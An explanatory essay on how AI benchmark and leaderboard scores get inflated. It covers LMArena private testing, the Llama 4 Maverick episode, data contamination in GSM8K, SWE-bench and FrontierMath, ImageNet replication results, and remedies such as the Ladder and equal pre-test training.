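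In its first public response, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The response disappointed Willison because it didn't address the main complaint. A company can test dozens of models, release the winner, and still comply with that rule.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer submits *N* identical copies of a model, and each copy's score is the true rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of *s* points. The highest score will usually be above the true rating, even though the average will be close to it. With two copies, the higher score exceeds the average by half the gap between the scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gap is 1.13*s* on average, so the developer can expect to gain 0.56*s*. The gain grows slowly with more copies, because each new copy is less likely to beat the best so far.

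| Identical copies tested | Expected excess of the best score | If *s* is 5 points | If *s* is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0*s* | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live Arena leaderboard without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

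LMArena, quoting slightly different figures, replied that the intervals around the two scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, since the intervals were roughly 20 points either way, which puts *s* at about 11, and two identical models will then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. LMArena also saw no evidence that the official ranks would differ. But nobody had claimed that one copy was better. A developer allowed to choose between the two scores would publish the 1069 and so benefit from the noise.

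The argument over larger numbers of variants was more heated. An early version of the paper included a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. LMArena objected that the simulation simply drew numbers from a bell curve centred on 1200. The critics had chosen the curve's width arbitrarily, and that width determined the result. LMArena's own simulation started from real votes and produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives the same figure for 50 copies if *s* is 5.

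The latest version of the paper simulates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. It estimates a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though one summary line still gives the old figure of 100. Its appendix also calculates the gain for identical copies, which is 17.7 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each. This is somewhat too high because the appendix uses an approximation, *s*√(2 ln *N*), that overstates the gain when *N* is this small. With the factor of 2.25 from the table, the same standard error gives about 14 points. So the two sides differ by only about three points on how much a developer can gain from luck.

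Three thousand votes is a favourable case for Arena, however. With about 1,200 votes per version, *s* would be 10, and a developer with 27 equally good versions could expect the highest score to be 20 points too high. Those 20 points would raise the model's expected share of wins against an equally good model only from 50% to 53%, but they would be enough to overtake several competitors in the crowded part of the table where Cohere's two copies landed.

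Arena's other defence is that an error due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. Suppose the winning version's rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The earlier contest doesn't affect new visitors' votes, so on average those votes will reflect the true rating. If Arena combines 3,000 new votes with the old ones, the excess falls to about 5.5 points, and after 27,000 new votes it is about 1. If Arena discards the old votes and uses only new ones, the expected excess is zero.

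### What fresh votes leave in place

A laboratory near the end of development usually has several candidate versions of a model, trained a little differently and good at different things. Singh and colleagues submitted two such versions of Aya-Vision-32B to Arena. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so it probably wasn't all luck, and Arena's visitors may well have preferred one version to the other.

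The two sides mainly disagree about how the simulation treats measurement errors and true differences between models. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena complained that the simulation mixed them up. Arena considered the true differences harmless, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the measurement error *s* is 5 points. The scores will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or 20.6 points. The top score should be about 2.0 standard deviations, or 41 points, above the average. Luck accounts for 5²/(20² + 5²), or 6%, of that lead, which is about 2 points that fresh votes will remove. The other 39 points will remain however many people vote, because visitors do prefer that version.

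Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether a spread of 20 points is realistic. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points. Cohere's two scores, 1059 and 1097, also have a standard deviation of 27, but two scores are far too few to establish the typical spread. Meta's 27 scores would be much more informative, but Meta has kept them private.

Whether the lasting gain is a good thing depends on why visitors prefer the winner. Its answers may be more accurate, or they may have a friendlier tone and a more attractive layout. If accuracy and presentation contribute equally and independently to the differences between versions, about half of the 39 points will come from presentation. More votes can't separate the two, since a vote for an attractive answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one. If versions with better presentation tend to be less accurate,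 the winner could be less accurate than the average rejected version. The process distortion would be a company releasing a model because it pleases Arena's visitors when another version would have served its customers better.

Arena's visitors differ from most companies' customers. Many are software developers, and the site limited questions to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

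The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested OpenRouter's rankings as an independent measure of usefulness. Companies use OpenRouter to send work to many different models, and it publishes how much each model handles. These companies pay for what they use and can switch easily, so they have good reason to choose carefully. At the end of April 2025, Willison found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first in OpenRouter's monthly list but only 20th on Arena. The two rankings measure different things, though, and price affects how much people use a model. Willison also pointed out that a single big customer could shift OpenRouter's list by switching models.

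Private testing also makes it harder to compare laboratories. Suppose one company's versions average 1200 and another's average 1220. If the first tests 27 versions with the spread used above and releases the best, and the second submits one typical version, the first will probably lead by about 20 points. The ranking would correctly show which of the two released models Arena's visitors prefer, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge which company generally builds better models. Willison asked for a footnote beside the top model listing how many versions its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

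### Training on visitors' questions

Private tests give developers data as well as scores, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers sees every question Arena sends it. When Cohere increased its private variants from one to three, the share of Arena's questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google, the two companies with the most data, had each received about 20% of all the data Arena had produced. Another 83 models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

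Arena's choice of which models to show adds to the difference. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the battles that the critics sampled, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because each is the highest daily value from samples of only 100 to 200 battles, and so is a kind of best-of-*N* result. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also said the critics had undercounted open models by leaving out models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, and that the open models' share was 40.9% rather than the critics' 8.8%.

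To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training mixture. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the mixtures. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. The paper's most-quoted number, 112%, is the relative increase from the first win rate to the last.

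LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not Arena. ArenaHard has a fixed list of questions, and people don't vote on the answers. The critics had chosen it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on models that nobody had trained for this experiment, and Goodhart's warning applies to this kind of correlation. A copy trained on Arena conversations might have learned to get higher scores from GPT-4o without improving nearly as much in people's votes. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data would raise a model's Arena score, but the 112% figure is weak evidence of how much.

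It also provides a small check on whether the training made the model better in general. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. This looks like the pattern expected of indicator corruption, but the comparison is less convincing because the two tests measure different abilities. A model can become much better at answering people's questions without knowing any more facts.

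Some of the benefit may come from seeing the same questions again. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 questions again, word for word, in January. A developer with a large sample of last month's questions therefore has a fair idea of what visitors will ask next.

The ratings of models that Arena stops showing can go out of date. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This shift doesn't raise the rating of a retired model that is good at Russian, but the model's old battles still affect other models' ratings. Arena's public code listed 47 retired models, while the critics counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing.

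### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was the clearest example of a developer tuning a model to Arena's voters. Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different Maverick model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

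Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but many people assumed that its score described the released model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta had not read the rules as Arena intended. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the released model to the site and promised to change its rules.

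Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said that cloud services were running Llama 4 differently, which could explain some of the poor results people got from the public model, but not the second-place ranking, which a different model earned. Meta called that model "experimental", so the case falls just short of falsification, though a reader would have needed to notice the word and guess what it meant.

Yann LeCun's remarks to the Financial Times in January 2026 support the suspicion that this wasn't an isolated slip. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had switched models between benchmarks "to give better results". He was not a neutral witness, because he was leaving to start his own company and, Particle.news reports, had come to report formally to Alexandr Wang, whom Meta brought in to run its new AI laboratory after Llama 4's poor reception. His remarks also concern benchmarks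 in general, so they don't show how Meta chose among its 27 variants, or whether it chose the experimental Maverick by its Arena score.

Maverick is mainly a case of indicator corruption. The score was a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model, but it gave little information about the one people could download. If Meta had released the experimental model to everyone, the score would have been accurate, and the public model would have used the same emojis. Some process distortion probably also occurred, since Meta's engineers spent time on a model whose main known use was to do well on a leaderboard.

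### What Arena has changed

LMArena first responded to the criticism with a rule for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel before a launch. It would mark the score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the mark and, according to the table above, could still have gained 8 to 15 points from luck.

The rules Arena had in force by 30 April 2026 are stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the score of any model tested under a codename as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This now applies however many variants the developer tested. Arena does not say whether it then discards the earlier votes, so the effect of luck in those votes on the score may disappear or only shrink.

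Another rule seems designed to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena will remove the model if the two differ. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles, and since July 2025 it has logged every change to its method.

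Arena also says that it reweights the votes so that showing some models more often cannot bias the scores. Reweighting addresses the effect on ratings, but a company whose models appear more often still collects more questions. A later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops a sentence that had let developers choose the standing instructions given to a public model during its test.

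Developers can still test several variants of an unreleased model, see the results in private and withdraw any variants they don't like, which is the freedom critics most wanted to remove. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to keep the score of every tested variant permanently public and to set a public limit on how many variants each company could submit. Arena's rules include neither measure, and they do not require developers to reveal how many variants they tried.

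The new rules deal fairly well with luck and substitution, where a company enters one model and releases another. They do little about selecting models for what voters happen to like, and Arena regards such selection as a service to developers.

### Who pays Arena

Arena now also sells it as a service. In January 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its revenue was running at $30 million a year. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. All four have their own models to promote. By June, annualized revenue from Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation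 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The research firm Sacra says that Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and questions in their evaluations, so Arena earns more when developers test more. If the private tests developers run before a launch are part of what it sells, strictly limiting how many variants they can test would cost it money. Washington's police also hired their own auditors, who still exposed errors that favoured the department.

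None of these accounts suggests that paying customers get better scores. Outsiders can use Arena's published data and code to check part of its work, though not the private tests. Publishing the number of variants behind each score would not limit how much testing Arena could sell, but it might embarrass the customers who buy the most.

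## How developers train toward a test, and how much it inflates scores

Unlike Arena, where visitors keep writing new questions, most benchmarks reuse the same ones, and many of these are on the public web with their answers. A developer can prepare a model for them much as a school prepares pupils for an exam. Developers and researchers disagree about how much of this preparation is fair, and several groups have measured its effect on scores.

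### From leaked answers to ordinary preparation

The Texarkana contractors inflated their results by teaching the answers. The AI equivalent is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, but it also happens by accident, because developers train models on trillions of words from the web, where popular benchmarks are easy to find. Researchers agree that contamination spoils a test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training data and tests, and outsiders can't calculate the overlap without seeing the training data.

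A developer can search its training data for test questions and delete them, but a search for matching text misses paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that test material can also arrive through datasets derived from a benchmark. Some developers search more thoroughly; *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings.

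A developer can also train a model on the kind of task a test uses without training on the test itself. If a benchmark offers four answers labelled A to D, the developer can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it is "not a malpractice". Developers often do it openly. The makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 reported putting instructions and answers into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The practice is defensible because people want models that answer questions, and models don't learn this very directly from most web pages.

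Scores can also influence training more indirectly. The developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 tried different mixtures of training data and used benchmark results to choose between them. Each choice carries a little information from the test into the model, even if no test answers enter the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an explicit version, which ranks web documents by how closely they resemble more than 14,000 benchmark examples and prefers the closest. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so this is far from copying answers. Most practitioners would call it engineering, but the risk is overfitting, where a model does better on the particular questions in a test than on new questions of the same kind.

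Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers did not ban the practice, so other athletes took it up. The comparison is persuasive if the training also makes people better runners elsewhere. For AI, a different test is needed to check whether the preparation has improved the model more generally.

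### A second arithmetic test

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI checked GSM8K in this way, using a new test they called GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI runs private leaderboards, so it had something to gain from doubts about public ones.

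Human writers wrote new problems without help from AI, after looking at three GSM8K problems and aiming for about the same number of steps. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks. The last check removed problems so that the size of the answers matched GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

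The new test, GSM1k, appears to be about as hard as the old one, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the lower scores. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones in the same time, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both tests. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 2-point drop in one model could easily be luck, but it is much harder to explain a drop in nearly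 every member of a family that way.

To find out whether leaked questions were responsible, the team measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have bigger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models, a version of Mistral trained further on mathematics, assigned the wording a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the published training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have collected similar problems or chosen between model versions by their GSM8K scores.

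Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the good results of the leading models. Their developers may have been more careful, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. High scores also leave little room for inflation, since a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 percentage points from knowing the answers.

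The overfit models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new test than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Equal practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of practising the task. They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

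Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the amount of computing used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report putting task-like material into pretraining, and 0 for older ones. So *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

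The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, *θ* was too small to distinguish from zero on either test.

Leaked MMLU answers could have produced some of the original gap, but another experiment makes it unlikely that they were the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage. These benchmarks are normally scored without listing the options, by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. When they scored MMLU by continuation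 instead, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The newer models were apparently better at handling the multiple-choice format, with little difference in knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model arithmetic as well as the format of a test. If the newer models had already studied such problems, they really were better at arithmetic when their developers released them. A customer who needs sums done would benefit from all 19 points, but a researcher would be wrong to take them as proof of a more efficient way to train models. After the models had equal practice, the apparent progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The average model also moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

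Those models are now old, but two studies from 2026 point the same way. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models practice for each of 24 benchmarks. Without the practice, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time on average. After equal practice, they agreed 88% of the time (Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Much of the apparent difference in ability was evidently a difference in preparation, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

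Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, examined models that other researchers had trained further to reason about mathematics. Published figures showed these models scoring an average of 27 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they were built from. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models on the test questions without the answers. Each model first learned from one solved example, then answered each remaining question many times and treated its most common answer as correct. After this training, the 27-point gap nearly disappeared.

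To check whether practising on the test questions was another form of contamination, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of one test and found that they scored almost the same on the other half. As an exception to the main result, models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead after all the models had practised, so some training gains do reflect better reasoning.

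Developers have little reason to practise less for a test if their competitors don't. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, in a mathematical model of current benchmarks, the competition has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers are doing, at least one of them could gain by changing its strategy alone. If every AI model gets equal practice before the test, then under some mild conditions the competition has one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

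### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers could write a second arithmetic test fairly easily, but doing the same for software engineering is much harder. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check that each fix works and breaks nothing else. Many of the original tasks were vague or unfair, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three checking each one. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model launches.

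On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Faulty tests make scores too low by rejecting good solutions, and contamination makes them too high.

OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests, choosing tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, had earlier estimated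 an error rate of 5–10% in a paper also called *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that failed all 82 tasks and passed everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about the tasks. GPT-5 received the details of each task, including the correct fix, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

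The two faults can combine when a model passes an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task never clearly specified, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

This is good evidence that models from three competing companies were contaminated. It doesn't show how many points each gained, and OpenAI published no estimate. So OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming goes further than its evidence. The projects are also popular and public, so a developer could contaminate a model with them unintentionally.

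OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because the faults include tests that accept incomplete fixes.

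*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that laboratories have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look good. OpenAI retired one it had built itself, which is evidence against a cynical reading, but it did so after progress had slowed and the benchmark was of little further use as advertising.

### Who could see FrontierMath

Private questions should prevent accidental contamination, but someone still has to write them, pay for them and decide who can see them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The public learned afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

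*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about the funding. Its author thought most of them expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private, and had heard second-hand that OpenAI could see both and used them to check models during development.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell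 contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise. But a promise about training would not prevent OpenAI from using the scores to choose between versions of a model, an option its competitors did not have.

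The 50 reserved problems were meant to settle such doubts. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch AI could test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published its explanation, so the set could not have protected the original o3 result. The set is also small. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its score on the 50 reserved problems and its score on the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the comparison could not reliably detect inflation of 5 points. OpenAI could also, in principle, have hired mathematicians to solve the reserved questions.

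### When researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The best evidence against Campbell's law in this area comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade competing for the best scores on ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. They had tested many variants of their models on the same images and published the ones that did well. If repeated use makes a test unreliable, the scores on these two benchmarks should have been misleading by then.

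For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels. They ran old and new models on the original and new test sets. Accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3–15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

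| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

A drop of 11 points looks like severe overfitting. Recht and colleagues split it into three possible parts: models had adapted to the old images, the new images were harder, or chance had produced an unusual sample. Chance could account for only a point or two with this many images. To separate the other two, they looked at how the drop changed from older models to newer ones. The results for ImageNet lay close to a line:

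new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point that models gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, so newer models did not have larger drops. They should have if researchers had been adapting their models to the old images, because newer models came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues also brought accuracy almost back to its original level by using only the easiest of their new photographs. So the new test was probably a little harder, and the models' improvement on the old test was real.

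Contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data, provide similar evidence. Kaggle scores entries on one part of its test data during a contest and ranks them on another part at the end. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though many contestants submitted entries repeatedly and some were competing for money.

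### Why a ranking can survive

Inflation that raises every score equally leaves the ranking correct, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. If model A would get 75% on fresh questions and model B would get 72%, B will overtake A only if preparation raises B's score by over 3 points more than it raises A's.

Preparation for ImageNet was fairly equal, because researchers normally trained on the same supplied images and published their methods so that others could copy them. Choosing between models by their test scores also reveals less about the test than one might expect. For *k* models that nobody has adapted to a test of *n* questions, the chance that any score is off by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* × e^(−2*ε*²*n*). With 10,000 questions and one model, the error is below about 1.4 points with 95% confidence. With 1,000 models, this limit rises only to about 2.3 points. The formula doesn't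 cover people who use each result to design their next model, but the ImageNet and Kaggle results suggest that doing so inflates scores less in practice than theory allows.

Language models lack the first of these protections. Each developer chooses its own training data and often keeps it secret, so one model may have practised a task millions of times and another hardly at all. The drops on GSM1k ranged from almost nothing to 8 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores. The reassuring ImageNet result seems to depend on equal preparation, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's finding that rankings agree much better after equal practice supports this. But that study compared different benchmarks, while Recht and colleagues compared two versions of the same one, so some of the disagreement it found before equal practice probably reflected real differences in what the benchmarks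 test.

Luck inflates the top score on a fixed benchmark, as it does on Arena. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. It advises developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the expected inflation.

### Hidden tests, submission limits and the Ladder

The simplest protection is to give contestants the questions but keep the answers secret, as Kaggle does. Organisers can go further and hide the questions too. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests like supervised exams, with identical conditions for every model and secret questions that are regularly replaced. Organisers would publish the old questions so that others could check them.

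Keeping a test secret has drawbacks. Someone has to keep paying for good new questions, and outsiders have to trust whoever controls them and have a harder time finding errors. Running a secret test on a company's model also usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, as the GSM1k team had to do. The team believed that companies don't normally train on such material, but held back some extra problems in case that was wrong. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, a sensible way to let others eventually inspect a secret test.

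Contestants who can submit many times can learn about a test's answers from their scores. On a yes-or-no test, for example, they can submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined entry will do well on that test but no better than guessing on new questions. Kaggle slows this down by limiting how often people may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. These limits also slow down honest contestants who want to know whether an idea has worked.

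In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a rule that limits how much each submission can reveal about the test set. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one point and a contestant's best score is 80%. An entry that gets 80.6% leaves the displayed score at 80%, and the contestant doesn't learn whether it was slightly better or much worse. An entry that gets 82.2% raises the displayed score to 82%, because the rule also rounds to the nearest point. Random guesses rarely improve a score enough to change the one displayed, so they reveal very little.

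With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst possible error grows in proportion to √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on error grows in proportion to the cube root of log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst possible error by 10, but the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26. On entries from a real Kaggle contest, Blum and Hardt found no statistically significant difference between the Ladder's leaderboard and Kaggle's own. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, though that contest had little overfitting for it to prevent.

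The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides small but genuine improvements, which make up much of progress. Its guarantee also needs a lot of data, and halving the error takes roughly eight times as many test questions. The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone had ten accounts, the test would have to be about ten times as large.

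None of these rules can protect a public benchmark that developers run on their own computers, because nobody counts their attempts. The rules also don't stop developers from training on the type of task in a hidden test, which they can often guess from its published examples. Giving every model the same practice before testing would correct for that, but the evaluator would need suitable training material, a lot of computing power and permission to retrain every model, including permission from companies that keep their models closed.

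## What developers leave out when they report results

A developer that runs a public benchmark itself also decides which results to publish. It makes at least seven choices between the first test and the finished table, and each can raise its score or widen its lead over competitors without the developer stating anything false.

| Choice | How it can help |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Publish the tests on which the model does well and omit the others |
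| Tasks | Use a subset that leaves out tasks the model tends to fail |
| Attempts | Count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds |
| Test setup | Give the model better tools, a more helpful prompt or more computing power |
| Rival versions | Compare it with an older or weaker version of a competitor's model |
| Baseline tuning | Spend weeks adjusting the new method and an afternoon on the old one |
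| Random seeds | Train from several random starting points and keep the best result |

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 different public coding benchmarks in 39 model releases by six companies over one year. A developer can have an innocent reason for leaving out a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU, where several leading models already get over 90% and the test can hardly separate them. A developer might also omit a test because it is expensive or because a rival does better on it, and readers usually can't tell which reason applies.

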